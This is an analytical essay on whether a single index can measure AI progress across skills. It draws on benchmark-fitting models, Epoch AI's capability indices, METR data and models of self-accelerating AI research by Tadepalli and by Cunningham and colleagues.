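$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(\theta - D_b)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0% and 100%. With one capability number per model, this formula explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

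An exact fit would have a strong implication. In the paper's estimates of algorithmic progress, capability is

$$\theta = k\log C + q,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. A better method that raises $q$ by $\Delta q$ has the same effect on $\theta$ as multiplying compute by $e^{\Delta q/k}$. Because every benchmark depends on the same $\theta$, this factor would be the gain on all of them. The equal-ratio condition would hold.

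Correlation between skills is weak evidence on its own that the formula is right, because skills with unequal gains also rise together when compute and algorithms grow together. The formula could fit such skills by giving the faster-improving one a larger $\alpha_b$, and the fit would not reveal that the gains were unequal.

Models that combine new methods with little compute are more revealing. One example is Microsoft's Phi 4, a small model from December 2024. In Epoch AI's price data, it matches the much more expensive GPT-4o on science questions, with 53% each, and beats it on advanced mathematics problems by 65% to 48%. On MMLU, however, it falls short of the 86% that the original GPT-4 had reached in early 2023. An older model that matched Phi 4 in mathematics would probably have known more facts. One plausible reason is that text written by other models, which developers used heavily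 in the Phi series, teaches problem-solving more efficiently than it teaches facts. Phi 4 is only one model, but we would expect exceptions like it if gains were unequal.

The variation in scores that one number doesn't explain could also hide substantial differences between skills. Suppose models' capabilities have a standard deviation of 0.5 units and the formula explains 81% of the variation on some benchmark. The typical prediction error is then about 0.24 capability units, which is equivalent to roughly a fourfold difference in training compute. Some of this error comes from the tests themselves, so the differences between skills may be smaller. But a formula that predicts scores well can still leave errors equivalent to a several-fold difference in compute.

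Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Recent Anthropic models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one does worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. The paper also describes an analysis by Greg Burnham that found two main dimensions in the scores. One is general capability, and the other separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile.

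These patterns show that developers specialise, but a lasting difference between two developers doesn't mean that one skill improves faster than another. If the mix of specialists stayed the same as AI improved, an index could still satisfy Lewbel's independence condition. Researchers could test this by checking whether recent models score higher on coding than older models with the same overall capability, and whether the difference grows each year.

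### Training aimed at benchmarks

Developers can raise a test score without improving the skill as much as the score suggests, for example by training on questions very similar to those on the test. If they do this for coding but not for translation, coding will appear to have gained more even if both skills improved equally. Suppose each skill's gain is equivalent to a 4× increase in compute, but training on test-like problems raises the coding score by as much as another 4× increase would. The coding gain will then appear to be 16×.

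Benchmarks can also make gains look more equal than they are. If developers train for popular tests of mathematics, science and coding, scores in all three may rise at similar rates while skills that are tested less often fall behind. METR points out that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning. People may also create benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, but METR's benchmarks hardly test the skills they require.

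Selective reporting causes a similar problem, since a developer can publish the tests a new model did well on and leave out the rest. Epoch AI lacked independent scores for some benchmarks, so it used figures from a public database or from the developers. It also warns that using knowledge of a benchmark to guide training seems to have become more common since 2024, when the fastest price declines in its data began.

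*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for signs of both problems. It estimated every model's capability twice, once from nine recent benchmarks on which a major developer had published results and once from ten on which none had. The estimates from the developer-reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, since random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large.

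This doesn't rule out a bias large enough to matter. By the paper's central estimate, 0.12 units corresponds to about a doubling of compute. Developers may also train for a test without publishing their results, which would put that benchmark in the wrong group. Since each group mixes several skills, a strong bias in coding could also fail to show up in the average.

Epoch AI's newsletter post argues that training for benchmarks should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. That seems reasonable for progress as a whole, but comparisons between skills need more caution, since a twofold bias in one skill is as large as many of the differences we are trying to measure. Private tests, with a list of skills fixed before anyone sees the results, would reduce both problems.

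### Which skills seem to move together

The evidence for similar gains is strongest for competition mathematics, science questions and coding. Their time horizons all grew quickly in METR's data, and the prices of open-weight models fell at nearly the same rate for mathematics and science. But the estimates are uncertain enough that gains could differ twofold or threefold each year, and the effect of reinforcement learning suggests that mathematics and coding have recently gained more than science questions. Performance in mathematics and coding can also diverge, as Burnham's second dimension shows.

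General knowledge seems to have improved more slowly than mathematics. Epoch AI's prices and Phi 4's scores both suggest this, but they aren't independent, because Phi 4 is one of the models that set the price trends for mathematics. MMLU, the general-knowledge test, may also understate the gain. GPT-4 had already scored 86%, and some of the test's questions are faulty, which leaves little room for higher scores, so models may need a lot of extra compute for each further point.

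For computer use, the evidence suggests a late start rather than slower gains, but it comes from two benchmarks and ends in early 2025. METR calls its estimate for one of them, OSWorld, highly uncertain, and notes that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures OSWorld's creators examined. If poor clicking was holding systems back, a better tool for controlling the mouse could have produced a large jump in computer use without affecting mathematics.

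Driving has the slowest growth of any domain METR examined. That result is for Tesla's software, which is trained separately from language models, on different data and for a different purpose. Its slow growth would matter for an index of AI progress in general, but it wouldn't show that a single language model's skills had improved unequally.

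## Using several indices instead of one

If only some skills have nearly equal gains, we can combine those skills and report a separate index for each group. We can also group skills that are weakly separable from everything outside the group, though the two criteria can produce different groups.

In the uneven case, the gains were 2× in translation, 4× in mathematics and 32× in coding. We can pair these skills in three ways, and here we combine the gains in each pair using an equally weighted geometric average.

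| Skills combined | Index for the pair | Skill left alone | Variation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and mathematics | 2.8× | Coding, 32× | 6% |
| Mathematics and coding | 11.3× | Translation, 2× | 52% |
| Translation and coding | 8× | Mathematics, 4× | 92% |

The last column gives the share of the variance in the logarithms of the gains that lies within the pair and is therefore lost from the report. A single index of all three skills loses 100%.

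The first grouping preserves the coding gain exactly, along with the large gap between coding and the other skills. The pair's index must lie between 2 and 4, whatever weights we choose within the pair, but readers can't tell from it whether translation or mathematics gained more. Readers who assume 2.8× for each will be wrong by a factor of 1.4 for both. With a single average of 6.3×, they would be wrong by a factor of 3.2 for translation and 5 for coding.

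Reporting two numbers also helps readers whose purposes differ from the author's. Suppose a reader gives the three skills equal weight and has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so the exact index is 3.84×. The geometric average of 6.3× is 65% too high for this reader. Applying the reader's formula to 2.8× for the pair and 32× for the third skill, with two-thirds of the weight on the pair, gives 4.06×, only 6% too high.

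Now suppose a research laboratory's output is

$$Y = \sqrt{E_M E_C} + E_T,$$

where the subscripts stand for mathematics, coding and translation. Starting from one unit of each, the gains raise $Y$ from 2 to 13.3. Here the right group is mathematics and coding. Reporting 11.3× for that pair and 2× for translation is enough to calculate $Y$, although the gains within the pair differ eightfold. The grouping that lost only 6% of the variation is not enough. If translation had gained 4× and mathematics 2×, that report would still read 2.8× and 32×, but output would be 12.

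Grouping skills by similar gains suits a report with many possible uses. If the report has one known use, grouping by trade-offs is more suitable. Groups based on similar gains may need revising whenever a new method improves one skill in the group more than another.

### Groups in published indices

Epoch AI already publishes grouped indices of test scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and places models on one scale of general capability. Separate versions cover mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, if a model has a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, it does as well on mathematics tests as we would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

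The separate versions reveal differences that the general index does not show. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Anthropic's Claude models score higher on software engineering and lower on mathematics than their general ECI suggests. The mathematics gap may be narrowing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general scores.

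We can't use these indices to determine whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering, because Epoch AI rescales each one to match the general ECI, which would remove any difference in their average rates of progress.

Subject labels may also not identify the right groups. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. If the categories were natural groups, we would expect the correlation to be higher within them. The difference may not mean much, because each correlation comes from relatively few models and depends on which models were tested on both benchmarks.

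In other analyses, one number describes most of the differences between models. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, accounts for 79.4% of the variance. It is the only component larger than random data would usually produce. Burnham's second dimension, which separates coding from vision and mathematics, was only borderline significant by a similar test in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. These results support using a single index to compare models but, like other correlations between scores, they aren't evidence of equal gains.

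### One effective-compute number in GATE

Forecasters also have to decide how many numbers to use in their models. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, uses one number for all algorithmic progress. It simulates how investment in AI leads to automation, how automation raises economic output, and how part of that output pays for more investment.

The model represents software progress with a factor $S$, the number of effective operations that one physical operation is worth. If $S$ rises from 1 to 4, every chip counts as four, whether developers use it to train new systems or to run existing ones. Training compute mainly affects which tasks AI can do, while inference compute mainly affects how many "digital workers" are available to do them. These two effects are separate in the model, but both depend on the same $S$.

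Suppose a technique cuts the compute needed to run systems fourfold but doesn't help with training. Entering it as $S = 4$ gives the right increase in digital workers, but it also treats each new training run as four times its actual size, so the simulation would automate some tasks too early. If a new network design made difficult tasks possible but saved little compute on easy ones, a value of $S$ based on those savings would make the simulation automate the difficult tasks too late.

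Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge this limit in *GATE*. They also point out that one number can't represent steps that must happen in sequence and that extra chips can't speed up. Delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ FLOP. Important thresholds for automation might therefore arrive earlier or later than the model predicts.

They kept the single number partly because they think few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software. They also judged it infeasible to model cost savings and new capabilities separately, because researchers don't understand well how the two are related. This is a reasonable defence of a first forecasting model, but much of the evidence they cite comes from studies of prediction error or image recognition, which don't compare gains across tasks.

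### Narrow progress without broad progress

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, only the narrow capability that helps researchers find better algorithms feeds back into algorithmic progress. That progress can therefore accelerate while broad capability, which raises economic output, grows more and more slowly.

To see how, let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $g_A$ its growth rate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage by which broad capability rises when $A$ rises by 1%. If training compute stays fixed, broad capability grows at the rate

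$$g_{\text{broad}} = \varepsilon\, g_A.$$

Suppose narrow capability is useful enough that each 1% rise in $A$ raises $g_A$ by 0.2%. Algorithmic progress then accelerates even if compute and staff don't grow. But suppose each 1% rise in $A$ also lowers $\varepsilon$ by 0.3%. After a tenfold rise in $A$, $g_A$ is 58% higher and $\varepsilon$ is about half its old value, so broad capability grows 21% more slowly than before.

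In general, broad capability accelerates only if

$$\frac{d\log g_A}{d\log A} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon}{d\log A} > 0.$$

Cunningham and colleagues call the second term a superelasticity, because it measures how an elasticity itself changes. They suggest it could be negative if systems learn to optimise algorithms better than people do but lack the data to reach the same level in other practical work. Computers already outperform people on many well-defined optimisation problems.

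A single index made up mostly of coding and mathematics tests would hide this slowdown, because it would accelerate along with narrow capability. But the groups may not stay separate. A narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything.

Cunningham and colleagues return to a single measure, the ECI, to calibrate their model. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. Claude models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, so the gain works out at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

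In a METR note, two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration very loose and a first draft. The calibration also compares a gain in research work with a rise in general capability. We therefore can't infer from the 9% how much research productivity would rise if only narrow capability improved.

### Doing more tasks and doing tasks more efficiently

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a different division. His "capability" is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, which he writes as $\alpha$. His "efficiency", $\nu$, is the output that one unit of compute produces on those tasks. With inference compute $Z$, the supply of AI research labour is

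$$X = \nu Z.$$

The factor $\nu$ has no task subscript, so if it rises fourfold, the same compute can do four times as much of every automated task. The model therefore assumes proportional gains within this group, and the composite-commodity argument applies because $Z$ is inference compute that people can divide among tasks.

The assumption matters if the gains differ between tasks. Suppose efficiency rises 2× on tasks that initially use half of the compute for automated work, and 32× on the rest. With Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of substitution, 0.61, and compute free to move between tasks, this has the same effect as a 5.6× gain on every automated task. A researcher who tested only the tasks with the larger gain would report 32×. The model also gives each newly automated task the same $\nu$ as the older ones, which seems doubtful because a system that has only just become able to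 do a task may need many attempts.

Tadepalli also counts better work as efficiency, treating an AI that does a task outstandingly well as equivalent to one that does it adequately at low cost. He rejects this equivalence for research as a whole, because it would imply that enough first-year students could replace any great researcher, but he finds it more acceptable within a single task.

The research tasks are complements, so neither automating more tasks nor adding compute is enough alone. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. Even with unlimited compute, research output could be at most four times what the human researchers could produce alone, because they would still have to do the other half. Now suppose AI can do almost everything, but the available compute supplies only as much labour as 300 researchers. Together with 100 people, it can't produce more than 400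 researchers' worth of output, even if more tasks are automated, because the same compute would be spread across more tasks.

### The two conditions

Tadepalli asks whether software progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. Ideas become harder to find, so each doubling of cumulative research must more than double what the next round of research has to work with. This gives two conditions:

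$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1.$$

Here $g_\nu$ is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_R$ is the growth rate of research input, $g_\alpha$ is the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The efficiency return $r_E$ is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability return $r_C$ is the corresponding number for the limit that human-only tasks place on research output.

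For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5× a year, while research staff grew about 2.4× a year. The ratio of their logarithms is $0.92/0.86 = 1.07$. Half the weight in the efficiency estimate is on the cost of answering science questions, and the rest is on image recognition and language-model pretraining. None of the four measures AI research tasks, so the estimate is only right if gains on research tasks have been similar.

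Nobody has a complete list of research tasks from which to measure capability, so Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, its time horizon, and none beyond it. He then uses METR's timed tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. On his baseline estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work, but the figure ranges from 30% to 73% across the inputs he considers. The baseline relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. After removing the part of horizon growth due to extra training compute, he estimates a capability return of 3.45.

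Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges he considered plausible. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

| | Efficiency return above 1 | Efficiency return 1 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Capability return above 1 | 49% | 37% |
| Capability return 1 or below | 7% | 7% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because it depends on the input ranges and on historical data too noisy for a precise forecast. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be a major bottleneck, and it never reaches full automation of research, which some experts expect within a few years.

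### How a single index hides the bottleneck

The geometric average of 3.45 and 1.07 is 1.92, which appears well above the threshold of 1. If the efficiency return fell from 1.07 to 0.8, the average would still be 1.66, but acceleration would no longer sustain itself. No average can replace the two conditions, because a high return on one side can't make up for a low return on the other.

The smaller of the two returns does work as a single index for this purpose. Self-sustaining acceleration requires it to exceed 1, and at baseline it is 1.07. But the index doesn't show which return is smaller, so a policymaker who saw only the index wouldn't know which return to reduce. Cutting the capability return by a third, from 3.45 to 2.3, would leave the index at 1.07, while cutting the efficiency return by a little over 6% would bring it below 1.

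Tadepalli finds that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations. The efficiency data are the main reason to doubt this, because the four estimates range from about 1.1× to 3.2× a year. He calculates that learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold.

### The cost of each added index

The simplest advantage of a single index is that it needs less data. Suppose 20 tests each give an independent estimate of a gain, with a typical error of a factor of 2. If we split them into two groups of ten, each group's index is noisier than the combined one. With errors measured in logarithms, the separate indices are more accurate on average only if the groups' true gains differ by more than a factor of about 1.4. With two tests in each group, they would have to differ by more than a factor of 2. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks before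 it gives a model a score in a particular domain, because a score based on fewer would be too noisy.

Statistical methods can reduce this drawback by letting groups share data. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds that models' abilities in most subjects are close to their general ability, but differ from it in a smaller group of subjects. Estimating each subject separately would waste the shared information, and using one estimate for all of them would hide the exceptions. The same approach could work for gains. If we estimate an 8× gain from coding tests alone and a 4× gain from all tests together, and trust both estimates equally, we could put the coding gain at about 5.7×, their geometric mean.

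Each added index also requires assumptions about how it affects the others. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues separate efficiency in training models from efficiency in running them (inference). Each can affect its own progress and the other's, so there are four effects to estimate instead of one. With three kinds of efficiency there would be nine. The extra detail can matter because feedback through more efficient inference might produce self-sustaining acceleration when training efficiency alone would not. Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback is currently weak. When METR let AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents' progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

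Forecasting over many years is easier with one series. Individual tests become too easy and stop distinguishing between models, whereas Epoch AI can extend the ECI by adding harder tests. A group with only a few tests is more likely to have gaps. One number is also easier to explain and to put in a policy, and developers have less opportunity to advertise only the index on which they did best. Publishing a general index alongside the groups' departures from it keeps some of these advantages.

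An added index is worth measuring only if it could change the answer to the question. In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions hold together 49% of the time, while the efficiency condition holds 56% of the time and the capability condition 85%. An analyst who could measure only one of them would therefore do much better to measure efficiency, which also needs two inputs instead of five.
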